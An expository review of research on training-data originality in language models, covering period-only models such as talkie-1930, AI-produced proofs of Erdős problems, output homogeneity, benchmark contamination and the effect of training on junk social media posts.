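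Developers use indirect measures of variety. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models trained on about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, the team measured variety by compressing samples of text, since repetitive text shrinks more. The team also kept worked solutions that contained mistakes, because removing them would have reduced diversity. Compression can detect repeated wording, but a million sums with random digits would compress poorly even though they all use the same method, so a corpus could pass such a test and still teach very few ways of reasoning.

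## Models trained only on old texts

A developer can train a model only on documents written before a certain date, then test it on ideas that came later. If the model produces one of those ideas, it cannot have recalled the idea from its training data, unless later text has leaked into the corpus. Artificial tasks have a similar advantage, because researchers know exactly what the model has seen, but they use numbers and symbols instead of real language.

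The best-known model of this kind is talkie-1930. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes its training on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. Its developers believed it was the largest such model when they released it in April 2026. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which was built mostly from Harvard Library's scanned books. The paper also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models from a team of economic historians, and GPT-1900, by the independent developer Michael Hla. Hla later extended the cutoff by five years in GPT-1905. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) applies the method to Classical Chinese.

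| Model | Parameters | Training corpus | Intended cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, from 1913 to 1946 |
| GPT-1905 | 3.3 billion | About 40 billion tokens | 1905 |
| Lüshi-1840 | 1 billion | 1.2 billion tokens (single characters) | 1840 |

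All of these are small by current standards. Even talkie's corpus is less than a twentieth of the 5.9 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3.

### Talkie and its modern twin

Levine and colleagues trained a second model with the same architecture and the same amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of modern web text, to see what difference the old corpus made. The two models performed similarly on core language understanding and numeracy. The model trained on web text did better on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would be anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

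Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and differences in subject matter explain much of what remains. In their experiments, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained with the same amount of computation on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Poor transcription can therefore make a model do badly even if its sources are excellent.

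*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested the twins on the past instead of the present. Its benchmark has 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930, with answers drawn almost entirely from texts of the time. In one version of the test, a model chooses the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, and the alternatives are either wrong or anachronistic. The table shows the percentage of questions each of the two base models answered correctly in this version.

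| Task | talkie-1930 | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in period text | 39.5 | 18.2 |
| Answering from a specified viewpoint | 24.9 | 13.6 |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0 | 34.1 |

Each twin therefore does better on questions about the period it was trained on, as expected if the knowledge gap mainly reflects what the training data covers. However, when models had to write their own answers, those trained only on historical text could not match commercial models. The commercial models' greater general ability seems to matter more for writing a period answer than for choosing one.

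### Learning Python from a few examples

Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on text from before digital computers could learn to program. They showed pairs of old-text and modern models a few Python functions and asked them to solve problems from HumanEval, a standard programming test. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts worked. The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly as training computation increased. The old-text models' correct programs were all either one line long, such as a function that adds two numbers, or small edits of the example functions.

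The most interesting success involved a cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a word by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. If a is 0 and z is 25, the encoding rule is:

encoded letter = (original letter + 5) mod 26

Here "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26, which takes letters that pass z back to the start of the alphabet. The letter a (0) becomes f (5), and y (24) becomes 29, which wraps round to 3, or d. The model copied the function and changed one plus sign to a minus:

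decoded letter = (encoded letter − 5) mod 26

This turns f back into a. For d, the subtraction gives −2, which Python's remainder operation converts to 24, or y.

Levine and colleagues think this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but the line the model edited contains only three plus or minus signs. A model that copied the line and flipped one sign at random would be right a third of the time, and the test allowed many attempts. A cipher that multiplies each letter's number by 3 would be a harder test, because flipping a sign would not produce the decoder. Decoding it requires multiplying by 9, since 3 × 9 = 27, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 26.

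At best, the cipher shows a model applying a familiar idea in an unfamiliar notation. The comparison with the twin doesn't show whether old text makes a model worse at learning from examples, because the twin's modern corpus also contained code. A fairer control would be a model trained on modern text without code.

### The effect of old-fashioned wording

A model trained on old books may also do badly on a reasoning test because the questions are in modern English. Luo and colleagues examined this with HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They removed questions that needed knowledge more recent than the books, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, rewrite the rest in an older style. For example, "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

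| Model | Modern wording | Old wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-2 XL (modern) | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| talkie-1930 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3 | 36.0 |

Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie shrank from 15 points to less than 2. The rewritten set contained fewer than half of the filtered questions, so its difficulty may have changed too. But harder questions alone would not explain why TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 improved while the modern models got worse. Style could similarly distort a comparison between models trained on original and derivative corpora, for example if one was trained mostly on novels and the other mostly on reviews.

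### How later text gets in

A cutoff date is hard to enforce. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's corpus with software that searches for anachronistic phrases, but talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936 and list some of his legislation. Its output also contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a cataloguing problem. Libraries may date a journal by the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s can pass a filter with a 1913 cutoff. Modern introductions, footnotes and library stamps can also add later information to an old book.

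Liu had a more serious problem, because the Chinese collections gave no publication dates. He first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This method confused the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, with the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. When given a list of emperors' reign names up to 1840, the resulting model predicted the next one. Liu then used a language model to redate the books, removed suspicious passages and trained a new model.

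To test a cutoff, researchers measure a model's loss per unit of text on descriptions of events from different years. The loss is higher when the text is harder for the model to predict. Levine and colleagues measured this for nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. Talkie's loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. A modern model that Luo and colleagues used as a baseline showed no such rise, which is good evidence that most text from after 1930 was missing from Talkie's training data.

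Average surprise is much less useful for finding an isolated leak. Liu tested his new model on the annals in a history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927. The model's surprise, relative to a modern model's, was 38 per cent higher for entries on events after 1840 than for entries on events up to 1820. But a search of the corpus found at least four whole books that appeared to be later than 1840, along with modern notes and prefaces, and none of his tests on the model revealed them.

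Asking about particular events can miss leaks too, because these models don't retain or don't output much of what was in their training data. One version of TypewriterLM correctly explained and dated only 6.2 per cent of the pre-1913 events that Luo and colleagues asked about, and about one of the 1,168 later events. If it had the same 6.2 per cent chance of answering correctly about a leaked event, that success would suggest that around 16 of the later events were in its corpus. This estimate is very rough, but it shows why a low rate of leaked answers doesn't prove that a corpus is free of leaks.

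### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Researchers call this kind of challenge an Einstein test. In one detailed version, a committee would choose a breakthrough without telling the developers in advance, assemble the knowledge available before it, and give the system the problem that scientists faced at the time. The system could request experiments, and the committee would supply the results of any that were possible then. The system would pass if its theory was formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

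The test would examine the highest grade of novelty, the invention of a new concept. It would also partly solve the problem of judging a new concept, because testers already know which ones proved useful and don't have to wait decades to find out. But that knowledge could also lead them to give the model hints. A tester who knows relativity may select only the observations that turned out to matter, or generate a thousand answers and keep the one that sounds like Einstein, and would then be responsible for some of the discovery.

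GPT-1900 and GPT-1905 show how such a test could be set up and where it could go wrong. According to mhla's model card *GPT-1905*, the model's training data covers Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity or the photon. That is close to what physicists knew just before Einstein's papers of 1905. However, Luo and colleagues report that GPT-1900's fine-tuning used answers written freely by a modern language model. If the fine-tuned GPT-1900 suggested that light comes in packets of energy, testers would have to rule out those answers as the source of the idea.

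These models may also be too weak for a failure to mean much. On the harder part of ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science, GPT-1900 scored 23.9 per cent, about the same as guessing. TypewriterLM scored 27.9 per cent and talkie 35.6 per cent. A model that struggles with school science would probably not discover relativity, whatever its training data. A success would be much more informative than a failure, as long as the corpus contained no later texts and the testers gave no hints.

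The Ranke-4B version trained on text up to 1946 could serve as a control for the 1913 version, because general relativity appeared after 1913 and well before 1946. If the 1946 version could not explain the theory either, the 1913 version's failure to discover it might be due to the model's size or the wording of the prompt.

### Whether a new axiom can come from text

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models would fail the test for general relativity even if they were larger and trained on a perfect corpus. Zahavy uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between deduction, which works out the consequences of a rule, induction, which finds a rule that fits many cases, and abduction, which proposes an explanation for something surprising. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that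 models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He doubts that they can invent an explanation for which no words yet exist.

Zahavy argues that machine learning improves a model by reducing the error in its predictions, but Newton's theory of gravity left almost no error to reduce. Experiments had shown, to about one part in a billion, that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity acts on. The only known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet. Zahavy thinks that a system built to find a compact description of the data might also have added the planet instead of replacing Newton's account of space and time.

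Deduction could not have produced the theory's starting assumptions either, because it has to start from them. In Zahavy's account, Einstein found them by imagining physical experience. A person falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space would see objects fall as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Zahavy argues that language models lack the sensory experience needed for this step, and that acting in a physically consistent simulation might supply it.

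He concedes that a modern language model might do other parts of the work, such as noticing that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations conflicts with Newton's absolute time. Given Einstein's assumptions, he says, it could plausibly derive general relativity and use it to explain Mercury's orbit.

One objection to the argument from error is that a language model's training loss measures how well it predicts text, not the motion of planets. The physicist Ernst Mach, whose work helped motivate Einstein, had published criticisms of Newton's ideas about space, and a model trained on the literature of 1911 would have to learn to predict such criticism. That literature contained conceptual reasons to replace Newton's theory, even though the measurements gave little reason to do so. It is unclear whether a model could develop those reasons into a new theory.

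General relativity is also an unusually favourable case for Zahavy. Before special relativity, physicists had looked for changes in the speed of light caused by the Earth's motion and, surprisingly, found none. Even if he is right about general relativity, a model might still make discoveries for which there was more evidence. His claim about sensory experience is harder to assess. Old texts often describe falling, lifting and riding in carriages, and he gives no experiment showing that such descriptions are an inadequate substitute for experience. But nothing that Levine or Luo and their colleagues report from their own models comes close to a counterexample.

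If Zahavy is right, training a language model on original work instead of commentary would not enable it to invent new physical axioms, because no text provides physical experience. The choice of training texts could still affect how well a model combines known ideas or applies known methods.

### Period opinions and modern judges

Talkie's conversations suggest that a model can absorb opinions from the period of its training texts. In an example from Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, talkie called talking pictures "overrated" and predicted they would never replace silent films. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* compares it to an educated gentleman of the imperial era, well read but "full of bad ideas". Levine and colleagues warn that its output reflects the values of its sources and can be offensive. But these impressions come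 from selected conversations and don't show how consistently talkie favours a particular view.

The period also had no single set of values. One question in Underwood and colleagues' benchmark is about how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The correct answer is the view of an Indian nationalist historian in 1922, who gave Indians the main credit. One of the wrong options comes from a British colonial report of 1882 that credits Macaulay. Talkie scored higher than its twin on questions of this general type, which suggests that the corpus affects which viewpoints a base model can reproduce. But Talkie chose correctly only a quarter of the time, and some of its advantage may come from recognising old-fashioned prose.

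Post-training makes it harder to trace talkie's opinions to its old sources. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used preference training, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The judge's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

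After reinforcement learning, an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters wrote in listicles, the list-based style of many web articles. Levine and colleagues accept that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. Such feedback is a form of the selection that Ferbach and colleagues analysed.

Luo and colleagues tried to limit this influence by restricting each answer in their fine-tuning data to words from a particular pre-1913 passage, plus common function words such as "the" and "this". Modern models still helped write some of the questions and select the examples, so modern preferences could affect which old passages TypewriterLM learned from. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss modern social values, because finding them requires prompting for specific opinions and judging the answers.

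Post-training can also raise a model's score on one test and lower it on another. In Luo and colleagues' conversational test, Talkie's base model correctly recalled 2.9 per cent of earlier events, compared with 34.5 per cent for the post-trained version. On the knowledge and inference questions in *Chronologic*, where models choose the most probable answer, the base model scored 44.0 per cent and the post-trained version 25.1 per cent. The two versions' pretraining data contain nearly the same facts, so these differences mostly concern how the models express what they learned.

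### Old text can be derivative too

Levine and colleagues point out that modern language models are closely related, because nearly all of them learned from the web, either directly or through text written by other models. A model trained on old books can help show which habits come from that shared source. Another advantage is that its pretraining corpus should contain no chatbot output and almost nothing about modern AI.

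But old texts are not necessarily original. Nineteenth-century newspapers often reprinted one another's stories, and old libraries contain abridgements, commentaries and textbooks as well as first-hand accounts. Liu removed a book if at least 70 per cent of the clauses he sampled from it also appeared in a larger book. About a tenth of the books that had passed his dating checks met this condition, though they contained only 5 per cent of the text. Like other deduplication figures, these are only lower bounds on how much of the corpus is derivative.

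The training data of talkie and its twin therefore differ in period, subjects, transcription quality and the amount of model-written text, and the amount of copying may also differ. Researchers could come closer to isolating the effect of copying by training two models on text from the 1890s. They could train one on patents, trial records and scientific papers, and the other on digests, reviews and reprinted news, with matched subjects and equally good transcriptions.

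## How original deployed models are

Commercial models are far more capable than models trained on old books, but observations of their originality seem to conflict. When people ask for a metaphor, models from rival companies tend to give the same one. Yet in 2026, models from some of these companies solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

### Similar answers to open-ended requests

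In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat themselves and one another. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. Each model answered each request 50 times. They then converted the answers into embeddings and calculated the similarity of each pair, on a scale where identical texts score 1 and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2.

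When one model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Asked to advertise a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Alibaba models produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

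Newer models give similar results. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors on 12 topics. Metaphors from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805. Of the 750 metaphors for time, 80.5 per cent involved a river.

However, Schaeffer and colleagues think the original paper exaggerates the problem. Two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will score far above 0.2 even if their ideas differ. When the team compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety.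 Models therefore do repeat ideas, but a score of 0.8 is weaker evidence of this than it first appears.

Neither study compares the models with people, who have described time as a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that most submissions came from language models. It is therefore unclear whether models' answers to these requests are less varied than people's.

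Some of the repetition is easy to reduce. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked the model for metaphors from a poet known for startling imagery, or told it to avoid the obvious choice, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 34 per cent of the answers they could classify, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

### Solving open problems

Mathematics provides clearer evidence of new results, because an open problem has no published solution to copy and software can check a proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on 68 unsolved conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. To solve one, a model had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each model had one attempt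 per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved two. Two older OpenAI models and two Anthropic models solved none.

OpenAI soon announced many more results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and in October 2026 published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372, which would be about 230 problems, or 6 per cent of those it tried. The number tried matters because companies often announce successes without saying how many attempts failed, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how much human guidance the others involved.

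It is also hard to judge how new a solution's ideas are. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may require only a small change to a known method. They say many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure and that the solutions slightly modified well-known techniques. They name three important exceptions, including the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. Quanta Magazine reports that one AI solution used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. That solution applied a known method to a new problem and did not introduce a new concept. Quanta also reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days.

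### What a checked proof establishes

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to check that the statement matches the original problem. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone left out "greater than 2", Lean would accept a disproof, because 2 is not the sum of two primes, but the real conjecture would still be open. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against this by fixing the statements in advance and rejecting any proof of a different one.

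OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent of its 372 results. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three manuscripts because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) and repaired 14 others. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the 68 conjectures, listed 17 as solved, many of them through OpenAI's release.

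In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In October, OpenAI claimed a result about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but it has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it.

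The Navier–Stokes result also shows how hard it can be to separate a model's contribution from its sources. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Lean cannot settle the dispute, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the idea. To settle it, outsiders would need to see the training data, the prompts, any documents the model could consult and a full record of its attempts.

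Adamczewski and Bloom's test controls for some of these factors. The models worked without human guidance or internet access and could consult a library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. But their training data may have included newer papers with partial results, so it is still unclear how much of a proof came from existing work.

### Typical answers and repeated attempts

A model can give conventional answers most of the time and still occasionally produce something new. Similarity scores average over all its answers, whereas a mathematical discovery needs only one success that a checker can identify. Among the answers that gave a single metaphor for time, 85 per cent used a river. A random sample of 20 of these answers would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one without a river. A person would have to judge whether that alternative was any good, whereas software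 can check thousands of proofs and discard those that fail.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows how much results vary between attempts. Epoch reran GPT-6 Astra several times on most of the problems, often with larger budgets and different software around the model.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 |
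| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 |
| Other problems | Unsolved | 0 of 172 |

If Astra had a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would fail all three attempts about half the time, so it may have been able to solve some of the problems it failed. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

Astra solved two of the problems on every attempt, so repeated attempts cannot explain those successes. But a single attempt could last many hours, during which the model could run calculations, test partial proofs in Lean and revise them. Lean therefore provided outside information throughout the search, much as the rules of the game did for AlphaZero, while a model asked for a metaphor gets no comparable feedback.

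### How post-training narrows output

Repetition in a finished assistant does not have to come from its pretraining data. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) cites experiments by Kirk and colleagues (2024) that measured the variety of outputs at different stages of post-training. Variety held up after fine-tuning on example answers but fell notably after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The pretraining data were the same in both cases, so they alone cannot explain the fall.

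Jiang and colleagues found one possible cause in reward models, which developers train to predict human ratings and then use to score answers during reinforcement learning. The reward models' scores agreed less well with people's ratings when people thought several answers were about equally good. If a reward model consistently gives a higher score to one of two equally good answers, training will make that answer more common. Ferbach and colleagues analysed this kind of selection.

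Training on correct answers can also reduce variety. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar analyse STaR, a method that trains a model on its own successful solutions. Suppose that the model gives two correct solutions probabilities p₁ and p₂, and that ρ is the total probability of all correct solutions. In their analysis:

rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = (p₁ − p₂)/ρ

The more common solution therefore pulls further ahead of the other, and its lead grows faster as it widens. If these are the only correct solutions and the less common one starts with 40 per cent of the correct answers, its share falls to 16 per cent after three units of training time and to 4 per cent after five, even though nothing is wrong with it.

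The result depends on the training method. GRPO, a popular form of reinforcement learning, doesn't favour either correct solution, but random differences between batches can still eliminate one. DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, pushes the probabilities of correct solutions towards equality, though it doesn't distinguish a new idea from a new wording. The equations assume that each solution's probability can be adjusted separately, but in a real network, training on one solution can change the probabilities of many others.

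### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. According to Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's summary, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model produce its existing solutions more often. The model succeeds more often on its first attempt, but the range of solutions it can find doesn't grow. If this is right, the variety of pretraining data could limit what later training can achieve.

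A finite number of attempts cannot distinguish a very rare solution from an absent one. If a model finds a solution once in 10,000 attempts, there is only a 2 per cent chance that it will appear in 200 attempts. If reinforcement learning then makes the solution common, the model would seem to have gained a new ability, although training only raised the probability of something it could already do.

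Higher probabilities also matter in practice for long arguments. Suppose a proof has five steps and the model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. It would complete the proof once in 100,000 attempts. If training raised the chance for each step to 90 per cent, the model would succeed 59 per cent of the time. The model could already produce every step before that training, but almost nobody would have seen it complete the proof.

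Training on games provides some evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow a model. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on a simplified version of Codenames, in which a player gives a one-word clue that links several words on a board. "Platform", for example, could connect chair, altar and stage. Another model guessed the words, and the reward depended on how many it got right and wrong. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, improved modestly on eight of ten creativity tests. The two smaller models became better at reasoning but less creative.

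Deshpande and colleagues also cite several papers in which training on games improved scores on unrelated reasoning tests. These gains don't refute Yue and colleagues, because a higher average score may come from making existing abilities more reliable.

### Restoring variety

Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, tried to recover some of the variety that models lose in post-training. They generated 12,000 texts by switching between a base model and its post-trained version. The base model chose words where many continuations were plausible, while the post-trained model handled punctuation and more predictable words. They then tagged the base model's passages and fine-tuned the post-trained model on the tagged texts, so that it could learn when to write more freely.

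The table shows how much the stories for each prompt differed from one another, and another language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well they followed the prompt.

| Model | Difference, before | Difference, after | Relevance, before | Relevance, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.309 | 0.458 | 3.99 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.290 | 0.395 | 4.26 | 3.84 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.250 | 0.295 | 4.91 | 4.31 |
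| Qwen3 8B | 0.399 | 0.369 | 3.36 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.253 | 0.301 | 4.76 | 4.01 |

Variety increased in four of the five models, but relevance fell in all five, so some of the new variety may come from stories that stray from the prompt. Human readers still found the new stories more creative than those of the post-trained models in 70.3 per cent of comparisons. After the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, the treated version of Qwen3 8B also scored about 5 points higher than the untreated one on MATH, a set of competition problems. Greater variety may not explain the higher score, because Qwen3 8B is the one model whose stories became more alike on the measure in the table, though other measures showed an increase in variety.

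Models generated all the training texts in this experiment. Synthetic data can therefore increase the variety of a model's output as well as reduce it.

### Reworded test questions

A high score on an ordinary reasoning test is weaker evidence of novel reasoning than a solution to an open problem, because the training data may contain reworded versions of the test questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's published training data for them. They counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. For example, one test problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a different program for the same task.

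The team searched all the post-training data and 1 per cent of the pretraining data. They found duplicates for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of problems in a test drawn from the programming site Codeforces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates.

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in each of three tests. They then tested it on the other half and, as a control, on a related test. The ranges in the table cover different ways of rewording the questions.

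| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy on the other half after | Control before | Control after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3 | 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9 | 28.4–36.8 | 50.1 | 49.3–50.7 |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | 46.4 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 67.0 |

Olmo 3 improved by at least 20 points on MuSR questions whose reworded versions it had never seen, but not on the control. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, since the model seems to have learned how to handle one test rather than how to reason in general. This interpretation is uncertain because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the control, which may have been too hard to reveal any improvement. The model may also have learned a useful method from the worked answers to the training questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote.

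The other tests don't fit the same pattern. Rewording made no difference or hurt performance on ZebraLogic. Training on reworded MBPP exercises improved performance on the control, HumanEval, as well, which is evidence of a more general gain.

Even rare duplicates of test questions in training data can raise benchmark scores. The team estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP question. When they added reworded MuSR questions at that rate, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half of MuSR than versions trained without the duplicates, although part of Olmo 3's gap came from the version without duplicates getting worse.

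An open problem has no known solution for a model to have seen in training, but the model may still have seen most of the steps of a solution in separate papers.

### Separating data from the rest of training

Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data sources or contamination from synthetic text could explain why different companies' models give similar answers. They add that the causes remain unclear because developers keep training details secret. Companies may also use similar preference data or reward similar styles. A river metaphor, for example, could come from centuries of human writing, from earlier models' output or from raters who liked it.

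Comparisons between commercial models have the same problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the Erdős problems and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, but outsiders don't know how their training data, size and post-training differ. Astra's success shows that a model whose undisclosed training data is probably partly derivative can solve open problems, but not how well the same model would have done with more original data.

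Open models such as Olmo 3 allow a more direct test. Researchers could count how often texts in the pretraining corpus compare time to a river, then measure how often the base model and the finished assistant produce the same comparison. If the rate were similar in the corpus and the base model but much higher in the assistant, post-training would be the more likely cause.

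## Further training on short, popular social media posts

Outsiders can continue training a model on text of their choice if its weights are public. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) did this with posts from Twitter (now X) to test whether trivial online content makes language models reason and behave worse, and whether the damage lasts. "Brain rot" is a popular name for the harm that such content supposedly does to people's minds. In October 2026 the team published a revised version of the paper with a new comparison group and several extra experiments.

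### Two definitions of junk

The team took posts from a public collection of one million and defined junk in two ways. One definition, M1, uses only length and popularity. A junk post has fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, while a control post has more than 100 tokens and none of these responses. Only 1.3 per cent of the posts are that long, so the team found 1.22 million tokens of control text and used about the same amount of junk. The junk set therefore has more than 40,000 posts and the control set has fewer than 12,200.

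The other definition, M2, concerns content. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labelled a post as junk if it contained, for example, clickbait, a conspiracy theory or boasts about exotic holidays, and as high-quality if it was accurate, thoughtful or educational. Three graduate students labelled a sample by the same rules. In the version of *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, the students' labels matched the model's on 107 of 141 posts (76 per cent). Chance alone would produce about 53 per cent agreement.

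Xing and colleagues started with four models that had already gone through post-training: Meta's Llama 3 8B and three Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model to predict the next token in the posts, then trained it on 5,000 instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset. For comparison, they also trained each original model on the Alpaca data alone.

### Results for Llama 3 8B

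To see whether more junk does more harm, the team mixed junk and control posts in different proportions. The table shows Llama's scores on three tests. ARC-Challenge is the harder part of the ARC school science test, and here the model had to write out its reasoning. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text. AdvBench contains harmful instructions, and a higher score means riskier answers.

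| Share of junk | ARC, M1 | ARC, M2 | RULER, M1 | RULER, M2 | AdvBench risk, M1 | AdvBench risk, M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No posts at all | 77.2 | 77.2 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 61.4 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 76.6 | 89.7 | 93.8 | 68.0 | 83.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 77.6 | 89.7 | 93.4 | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 77.3 | 80.0 | 93.0 | 89.0 | 89.6 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 77.6 | 79.0 | 92.9 | 90.6 | 89.8 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.2 | 88.8 | 84.4 |

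Under M1, the ARC score fell with each increase in the share of junk, but most of the loss came after junk passed half of the mixture. Under M2, the score stayed near 77 until no control posts were left, so keeping them at a fifth of the mixture was enough to prevent the decline. This matters because a general pretraining corpus would contain far more than a fifth of other text.

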